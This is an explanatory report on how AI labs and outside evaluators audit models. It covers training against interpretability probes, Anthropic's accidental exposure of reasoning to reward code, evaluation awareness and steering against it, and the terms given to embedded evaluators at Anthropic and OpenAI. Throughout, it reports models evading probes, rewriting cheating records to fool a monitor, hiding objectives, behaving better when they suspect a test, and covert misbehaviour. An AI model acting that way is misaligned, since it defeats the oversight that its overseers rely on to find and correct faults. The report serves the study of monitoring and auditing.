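*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest example of useful training on probes. The team at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B to fix its own factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims and corrections with web search, and the team trained probes to imitate its verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, the model could maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes supplied the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore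 raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its activations alone.

The full system made 58% fewer factual errors. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place, 35 from leaving corrections in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The reward probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini. In one test after training, the probes identified good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's.

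The frozen copy probably explains only part of the result. The detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also read only the original model's activations, and their models still evaded it through their wording. It may matter more that their labels rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, whereas nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured factual errors for their own sake. Goodfire's probes were also more complex than linear probes, and Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which such probes resisted evasion better. Prasad and colleagues themselves say that the result might not hold under further training.

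### An unintended link at Anthropic

A lab can also train on a monitor's evidence by accident. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read a model's activations or written reasoning, but its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed two exceptions. In one, filters with access to earlier models' reasoning had screened some training examples. In the other, a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

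The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. The 8% measures exposure, and some of the exposed code may have ignored the reasoning. But in some cases the code included preference models, which judge the quality of a response and could easily have reacted to the reasoning.

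A model's written reasoning isn't part of its internals, but the mistake that lets reasoning affect a reward could also let a probe's score affect it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes two checks that would work for either. A person could read about 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of all inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. A lab could also change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and see whether the reward changes.

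The first check is much less likely to catch rare errors. An earlier error in training Opus 4.6 exposed less than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. Redwood Research guesses that someone could have spotted the larger error in a few hours and that a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of weeks to build. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on the model's written reasoning, which may explain why the company paid less attention to this problem.

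### The case for using interpretability in training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers currently find out what a model has learned only after training it. For example, a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang learns both arithmetic and slang. Goodfire wants to split each gradient into labelled parts so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. Simply deleting the slang direction from the gradient fails because the model learns to represent slang another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't oppose what the model is learning from the data.

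*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a similar point about incentives. If the model can do well only by defeating an intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. When another good solution is available, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. This would explain much of the difference between Goodfire's results and Cundy and Gleave's. The post also argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that internals may be the best place to check whether a model did something for the right reasons.

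Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, joins diagnosis and correction more closely. It describes earlier tools for questioning activations as read-only, and argues that the best evidence for a diagnosis is whether the correction works. In one example, a doctor asks why a medical model recommended surgery. A second model, the investigator, reads the medical model's activations and reports that hair colour played a part. The doctor objects, and the system computes a gradient through the investigator to change the medical model's weights until the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour matters.

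The system then asks the investigator the same question on test cases to verify the fix. This is a weak check, because training has just optimised for that answer. A better check would be to change only the patient's hair colour and see whether the recommendation changes. Barez's agenda is a plan, not a finished system, but it does propose intervention tests and monitoring for side effects elsewhere. The doctor's correction would also need approval as a change to stored weights.

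### The case for keeping detectors apart

The main argument against using inspection results in training is that a lab needs some evidence that hasn't been shaped by training. A critic replying to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that a lab that trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. If the lab trains on the internals too, finding no problem there may only mean that the model has learned to hide it. The critic also expects labs to use any method that helps unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, and thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

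The post replies that a model's internals can be read in more than one way, so if one kind of probe breaks, a different tool may still work. It adds that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to serve as the final check. Its greater concern is that repeatedly retraining a probe during training could gradually make the model hard for any probe to read. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to defeat probes than to defeat monitors that read only text, because representations a model depends on are hard to replace. But it says lie detectors aren't ready to be used for training.

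Separation seems most important for deception. Wehner and Fritz could train new probes because a text classifier identified toxic replies, and Goodfire could check facts on the web. If a model has learned to hide a lie from both readers and probes, the lab may have no reliable labels for training a new probe.

### Four possible rules

The table sets out four rules a lab could adopt. The tests for failure are mostly a synthesis.

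| Rule | What it preserves | What would show it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban training on readings | Every detector as an independent check | The reward moves when someone changes only the reading |
| Use separate detectors for training and audit | The audit detector, if the two make different mistakes | Both lose accuracy together on newly labelled examples |
| Hide the audit detector from the training team | A check the team can't deliberately aim at | Candidates pass more often without behaving better |
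| Allow recorded exceptions | Knowledge of which detectors training may have affected | Someone finds a use that isn't in the record |

Anthropic already combines a ban with held-out checks. It doesn't train against its audits or its monitoring of training and deployment. When one of these reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it, then develop a fix using training data that resembles neither the test nor the check that found the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that the results can still influence training indirectly, but a model has much less opportunity to learn the quirks of a particular monitor.

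Goodfire suggests using separate detectors for training and auditing. Training needs tools that use little compute because they run constantly, while an audit before release can use slow, compute-intensive ones. Goodfire says that this and all other solutions are hypothetical so far, and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts could fail together. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agree that their techniques probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

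Hiding a detector protects it only if the team can't keep asking for results. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing the hidden check, and the team submits 20 independently trained faulty models. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating so that a monitor would be less likely to notice. When Mythos Preview had one attempt, the monitor still gave a severe rating to every type of cheating it had previously caught. When it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of those types were rated below severe. Auditors should therefore limit the number of submissions and return as little detail as they can.

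A recorded exception should name the detector, the model and the fault, and give the detector's accuracy on independently labelled examples before and after training. Exceptions make most sense for faults that a lab can check another way, such as factual errors or an irritating writing style. For lie detectors and probes for evaluation awareness, a ban is the better default, and labs should run experiments only on test copies. Even with a ban, the lab should retest its probes after every major training run, because ordinary training can also make them less accurate.

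## What an outside evaluator needs to inspect and to change

A lab's own auditors can ask for more access whenever they find something odd, but outside evaluators usually have to agree on access with a company that would rather grant less, before they see the model. So they need to know in advance which questions they can answer by prompting the model, which require inspecting its internals, and which require modifying them.

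### What prompting can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an evaluator has to guess which ones matter. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, for example, mostly failed to find a secret loyalty by questioning the model. Questioning can prove that a fault exists, but not that there is none. A developer who learns the questions can also train the model to answer them well and leave the fault in place.

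With access to internals, an evaluator can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, including gibberish that nobody would think to type. The evaluator can also alter the model's activations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. If this attack fails, a prompt is less likely to succeed. A successful attack is only weak evidence that a prompt would work, because perhaps no real prompt would produce the altered activations. Or the evaluator can fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer tried to train away come back after a few examples.

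The gradient search needs only permission to observe, while the other two methods need a test copy. Casper and colleagues classify all three under white-box access, but evaluators don't have to hold the weights to use them. They can use every technique on the paper's list that relies on the model's internals, except copying the model, through programs that run on the developer's servers.

One of their examples overstates what an evaluator can learn by reading activations. Suppose an evaluator worries that a model panders to users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that claim. But a capable model will almost certainly represent something the user has just told it, so the classifier will nearly always succeed and the evaluator will learn very little.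 Only an intervention on a test copy would show whether the model uses the information, as with the refusal probe that Joshi and colleagues discuss.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur defend simpler tests in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and point out that its results show how the system behaves in practice, regardless of its internals. It also exposes fewer secrets. They leave open when an audit needs more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but didn't measure how much each increase in access improves an audit.

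### Measuring what access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by replacing the human auditor with a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model this network could access, how many queries it got, and how many parameters it had (their stand-in for computing power). Access started with only the model's answer and expanded to a raw score or word probabilities, then to the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

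In the first task, the auditor estimated a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|

Here f(x) is the prediction for a person x, and a is that person's group. The team trained 1,650 tiny classifiers with gaps of different sizes and allowed the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

The second task involved a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different query. For example, a bank whose model rejected an applicant might show the auditor the response for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. The team trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. To make the substitutions hard to catch, they took each substitute response from the closest input on which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

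The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the prompt called for deception and the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

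| Task and measure | Seeing more of the model | More data | A larger auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest auditors | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted answers (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUROC) | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

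The fairness result almost follows from the definition of the gap, which is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor therefore mostly needs more outputs.

When the developer substituted answers, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. Internals made this audit possible, but the detector was still weak, with an AUROC of 0.69 averaged over all the data and computing budgets. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over genuine activations for the wrong input. A developer who invented the activations might be harder to catch, though inventing consistent activations for several layers is more work than flipping an answer.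 Evaluators who can run the model themselves avoid much of the problem because they don't depend on the developer to report the model's answers.

Access to one hidden layer made lie detection more accurate and reduced the number of labelled transcripts needed. Without hidden layers, the auditor reached an AUROC of 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts. With one layer, it reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. A developer could therefore offer evaluators one layer near the output and keep the rest private. But the gain depends on the model. The reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where deeper layers further improved detection.

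However, these auditors had learned to spot lies told on instruction, and they did much worse on other kinds. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. Detection on Llama and Mistral was no better than chance in that test, and auditors who saw hidden layers did slightly worse than those who saw only word probabilities. Extra training data also usually made detection slightly worse. The auditors may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which would be little help when no instruction was given. An evaluator looking for an unfamiliar kind of lie therefore can't rely on more read access to find it.

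Goyal and colleagues varied only what the auditor could read. No auditor steered or fine-tuned a model, and none saw the weights or the training data. The first two tasks used networks with only three hidden layers, so the numbers from those tasks may not carry over to language models.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through an interface, as a customer would, and failed. This is probably the most direct evidence that outside auditors need more than prompts, but the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

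The training data may have mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included a fabricated research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes and avoided recommending doctors. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring.

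An earlier AI auditor had managed this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained on data that left out the fabricated documents. The autoencoder that worked may have done little more than help the auditor search the training data.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and a natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes activations in English. They trained the tool on ordinary text that did not include the fabricated documents. According to Anthropic, the auditor had no access to the training data and found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

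An AI auditor with a 12% success rate can make repeated attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰), though the evaluator would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

Some details make the result less impressive. The team had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, which helps a tool that reads them. The descriptions helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. Descriptions from a version of the tool trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When auditors could search the early training data, which contained the fabricated paper, searching alone worked well and the new tool added nothing. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse than those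 who could search only the early part, because they spent most of their time looking in the wrong place.

An evaluator needs only permission to observe to read the descriptions, but making the tool requires training altered copies of the audited model. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main phase of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. An outside evaluator must either train the tool on test copies or use the lab's tool and trust that the lab trained it honestly.

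### Recognising a test

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass any audit that consists only of tests. Some models mention their suspicion in their written reasoning, where an evaluator can see it, but others don't. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown but chose not to. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

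Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. These rates are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious. The team sampled 50 words or word pieces per transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one of them suggested awareness. If 0.1% of descriptions wrongly suggested awareness, those errors alone would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also missed some awareness on the blackmail test, where it found less than the model's written reasoning revealed.

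The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model. According to the card, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it. But the card includes almost nothing on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema is right to object. A 43% rate could be harmless or could mean the audit was largely worthless, and reading more transcripts wouldn't settle which.

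Changing the prompt is sometimes enough to show whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. In the one environment tested, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment needed no access to internals. Its result is tentative, but it suggests that tests can make Fable 5.2 look much more honest than it is.

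That experiment makes a model more suspicious, but an evaluator usually wants to make it less suspicious. Saying in the prompt that nobody is testing the model may not work, because the model has no particular reason to believe it.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's approach is to suppress the suspicion inside the model. For the audit of Opus 4.6, its researchers compared activations on a prompt that mentioned a test with those on a matched prompt that didn't. At each layer l, this gives a direction

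v_l = h_l(test) − h_l(control).

They then subtracted some of this direction at every layer while the model took the evaluation. A steering strength of 1 matched the length of an average activation at the model's middle layer, and they used strengths of up to 0.1, where answers generally stayed coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later checked whether the steering had affected the model's awareness as intended. On six evaluations, steering toward awareness made signs of it more common in the descriptions, and steering away made them rarer.

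Anthropic tried this kind of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some misaligned behaviour increased. Results since then have varied. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview became more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but that deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a larger rise in deception than earlier models had. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internals largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

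Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, got a larger effect by instead editing the written reasoning of the model o3, in a joint project with OpenAI. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing remarks about a possible evaluation raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Like a system prompt, such an edit changes the text the model continues from, so it falls outside the five permission classes. However, the evaluator must be able to see the raw reasoning and restart the model from an edited version, and editing can't remove a suspicion the model never wrote down.

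A system prompt sometimes works better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined a model whose output contains a marker more often when a situation looks like an evaluation. Saying in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation made the marker appear almost never on every dataset, and worked better than the steering vectors. Saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can also be evaluated. The model was built for research, and a more capable one might treat the assurance as a clue that it is being evaluated. An evaluator should still try the system prompt first, since it needs no special permission.

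### Whether steering distorts the behaviour

If a model behaves worse after an evaluator suppresses its awareness of tests, either it had behaved well only because it recognised the test, or the steering damaged it. The second explanation deserves attention because Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusals by steering with random directions. Their steering was much stronger than Anthropic's, but they applied it at one layer, while Anthropic steered at every layer. Indiscriminate damage to refusals would also make a model cooperate more with misuse, which was the main effect in Mythos Preview.

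The standard check is to repeat the run with a random vector of the same length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then steered its internal representation of the reward toward "penalty". The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number, so the steering hadn't simply confused it. (The original behaviour was fragile, though, and hard to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.)

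If a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary runs, 5% of runs steered with a random vector and 8% of runs steered to suppress awareness, then about half of the apparent six-point effect comes from steering in any direction. The evaluator would need about 1,050 of each of the two kinds of steered run to have an 80% chance of telling 8% from 5% at the usual significance level.

Most audits already have another control available, in the evaluations where the model shows almost no awareness of being tested. This was true of six of the nine alignment evaluations for Opus 4.6 before any steering. If suppressing awareness changes the model's behaviour on those six, it is unlikely to be because the model stopped suspecting a test.

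The vector needs checking too, because it may represent something other than awareness, such as the formal style of a test question. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) tested its vectors on a dataset of a different kind from the one used to build them. The score for a prompt with T tokens was the average

s = (1/T) Σ h_t·v,

and the study measured how well s separated the two kinds of prompt at each layer. This check needs only permission to observe. The study's summary plots the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 looks as informative as one with 0.8. For steering that difference is crucial, because at the first layer the vector points the wrong way and subtracting it would make the model more suspicious.

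The model might also notice the steering, which random vectors can't rule out. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of cases, named the concept in 71.2%, and raised no false alarms. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned models were also easier to steer than before. These results don't show that a model without this training would notice steering, but one that did would have strong evidence that it was being tested, which is the belief the evaluator was trying to remove.

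### Apollo Research's case for access

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators of deception should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects their results. It asks for the model's raw reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a lab has tools for steering against evaluation awareness, outside evaluators should get equivalent ones. More generally, they should have whatever access the lab's own evaluators relied on, unless the lab can show they don't need it.

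Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and would benefit from the access it recommends, but its argument is mostly sound. If a company's safety claim depends on a steered test, nobody can check the claim without running one. However, the rule of equal access gives labs an incentive to test less, because a lab that never steers its own models would not have to let outsiders steer them. It would be better to base access on the question under investigation.

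A lab could let an evaluator steer the model with a single prepared vector at a choice of strengths. This would protect the lab's secrets, because the evaluator would never see an activation. But the evaluator couldn't do the random-vector runs with only that vector, and couldn't check what it represents without reading activations. A useful service would run on an isolated copy of the model, accept vectors from the evaluator, and return scores on prompts the evaluator chooses.

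### The least permission for each question

The table is a synthesis. None of these questions requires access to the live model, permission to change its stored weights, or a copy of the weights to take away.

| Audit question | Least permission | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the model's predictions differ between two groups? | Prompts only | Strong for small classifiers, and the definition supports it |
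| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Observe, unless the evaluator can run the model | Moderate: 1,500 small classifiers and one kind of substitution |
| Is a reply a familiar kind of lie? | Observe, usually one layer | Good on four open models |
| Is a reply an unfamiliar kind of lie? | None known to be enough | Weak: detectors did poorly on new kinds |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Observe, preferably with a search of the training data | Moderate: repeated success, but on one purpose-built objective |
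| Does the model recognise tests without saying so? | Observe | Moderate for comparing tests, weak for absolute rates |
| Does telling the model about a test change its behaviour? | Prompts only | Suggestive: one environment and two models |
| How would the model behave if it didn't suspect a test? | Intervene on a test copy, and observe to check the vector | Suggestive: effects vary by model, and steering has side effects |
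| Does the model use a piece of information it represents? | Observe, and intervene on a test copy | Strong that reading alone can't settle it, weaker for any single intervention |
| Could fine-tuning bring back a dangerous ability? | Intervene on a test copy | Strong: several teams have reversed safety training with few examples |

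## What outside parties are granted today

In 2026, outside evaluators began working inside AI labs, where they can see training records and unreleased models that earlier evaluators rarely saw. The labs have published much less about who may look at activations and weights, and hardly anything about who may change a model.

### How outside testing used to work

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model through a remote interface. As of November 2025, OpenAI by default gave assessors models that it intended to release, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors also got the raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or a *helpful-only* version, which answers any request, however harmful.

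Making a model helpful-only requires further training. OpenAI did that training itself and gave evaluators access to the resulting model. The evaluators could see what the model would do without refusals, but they couldn't choose the training or repeat it with different data.

OpenAI kept even more of the work in-house for its open model gpt-oss. To find out whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking, it ran the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. Some of their recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That is probably true, but a lab could still run an evaluator's training recipe on its own machines.

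The contracts also required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and they made the outputs of unreleased models confidential.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside a lab with access to some of its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outsiders "employee-like access."

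### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

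Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Whether METR can read or change a model's internals presumably depends on what Anthropic's risk teams can do. Anthropic's auditors steered Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress its awareness of being tested, so access to the same tools could let METR steer a test copy. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed this, or to have published separate terms for reading activations, copying weights or intervening on a model.

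METR has already made a change at Anthropic, though not to a model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw this uncovered, in which changing a single setting made the agents' activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a reviewer who had only read about the system could easily have missed it.

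In a later assessment, between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the on-site work took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, none of which covered a model's internals. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

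In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. For this report, it had the right to redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it announced in October, possibly because the work had started two months before that announcement. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

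Anthropic also works with two other outside evaluators: SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, but that no standards yet exist for what they should be able to see. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years.

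### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions and the assessors' own announcements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of OpenAI's descriptions at length.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
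|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, six people | No length given | No length given | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models | Models in training | The largest reinforcement learning run so far | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Checkpoints | Selected training checkpoints | None listed | Relevant checkpoints from that run | None listed |
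| Internals | None listed | Yes, through Goodfire's own platform | None listed | None listed |
| Experiments | Its own tests, with tools and compute from OpenAI | Analysis of internals | Its own searches and elicitation experiments | Some of its own tools and evaluations |
| Changing a model | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

METR's "elicitation experiments" are attempts to bring out behaviour that a model doesn't ordinarily show. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model to do this and sometimes only prompt it, and it is unclear from OpenAI's description which METR may do. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed limits. The two organisations have also agreed in principle to another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

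Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions the team will investigate about whether models try to subvert their developers' control: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Activations might contain evidence on the last question that the model's written reasoning doesn't. Apollo Research argued earlier in the year that evaluators of deception need access to activations and fine-tuning. OpenAI's access list for the first stage of the pilot includes neither, though it does include training data, monitoring systems and records of changes made during training.

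Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The announcement doesn't mention activations, weights or any right to modify a model. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so if it asked for activations or a test copy of a model, the public would learn the answer.

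All four assessors may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the two reports Apollo Research plans, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can include what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

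Transluce has editorial control over its report, a clear improvement on 2025, when OpenAI required written approval. But it can't publish results about internal-only models. Only OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the unredacted findings about those models, which may pose risks inside the company months before the public can use them.

Critics thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards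 exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's complaint is about people and messages. Permission to observe activations and intervene on a test copy is also missing, and may matter at least as much to someone who wants to test a claim about a model's hidden reasoning. An employee can explain why the team built a monitor a certain way, but probably doesn't know whether the model's hidden reasoning treats the situation as a possible test.

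### Goodfire's double role

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose listed tasks include analysing internals. Its researchers will use the company's own tools to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

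This arrangement formally separates the two powers, since Goodfire reads the model and OpenAI's staff decide what to change, but Goodfire's findings may still shape the next model. Suppose Goodfire finds a direction in the activations that is active when a model cheats on coding tasks, and OpenAI uses that finding to choose new training data. If Goodfire later reports that the direction is rarely active, the cheating could have become less common or only harder to detect. Goodfire would also be judging a correction based on its own advice. For much the same reason, accounting rules restrict auditors from preparing the books they audit.

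Money makes the problem worse. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down the offer showed some independence, but Goodfire's staff and investors know that the organisation Goodfire is assessing might make another offer and might also buy its tools.

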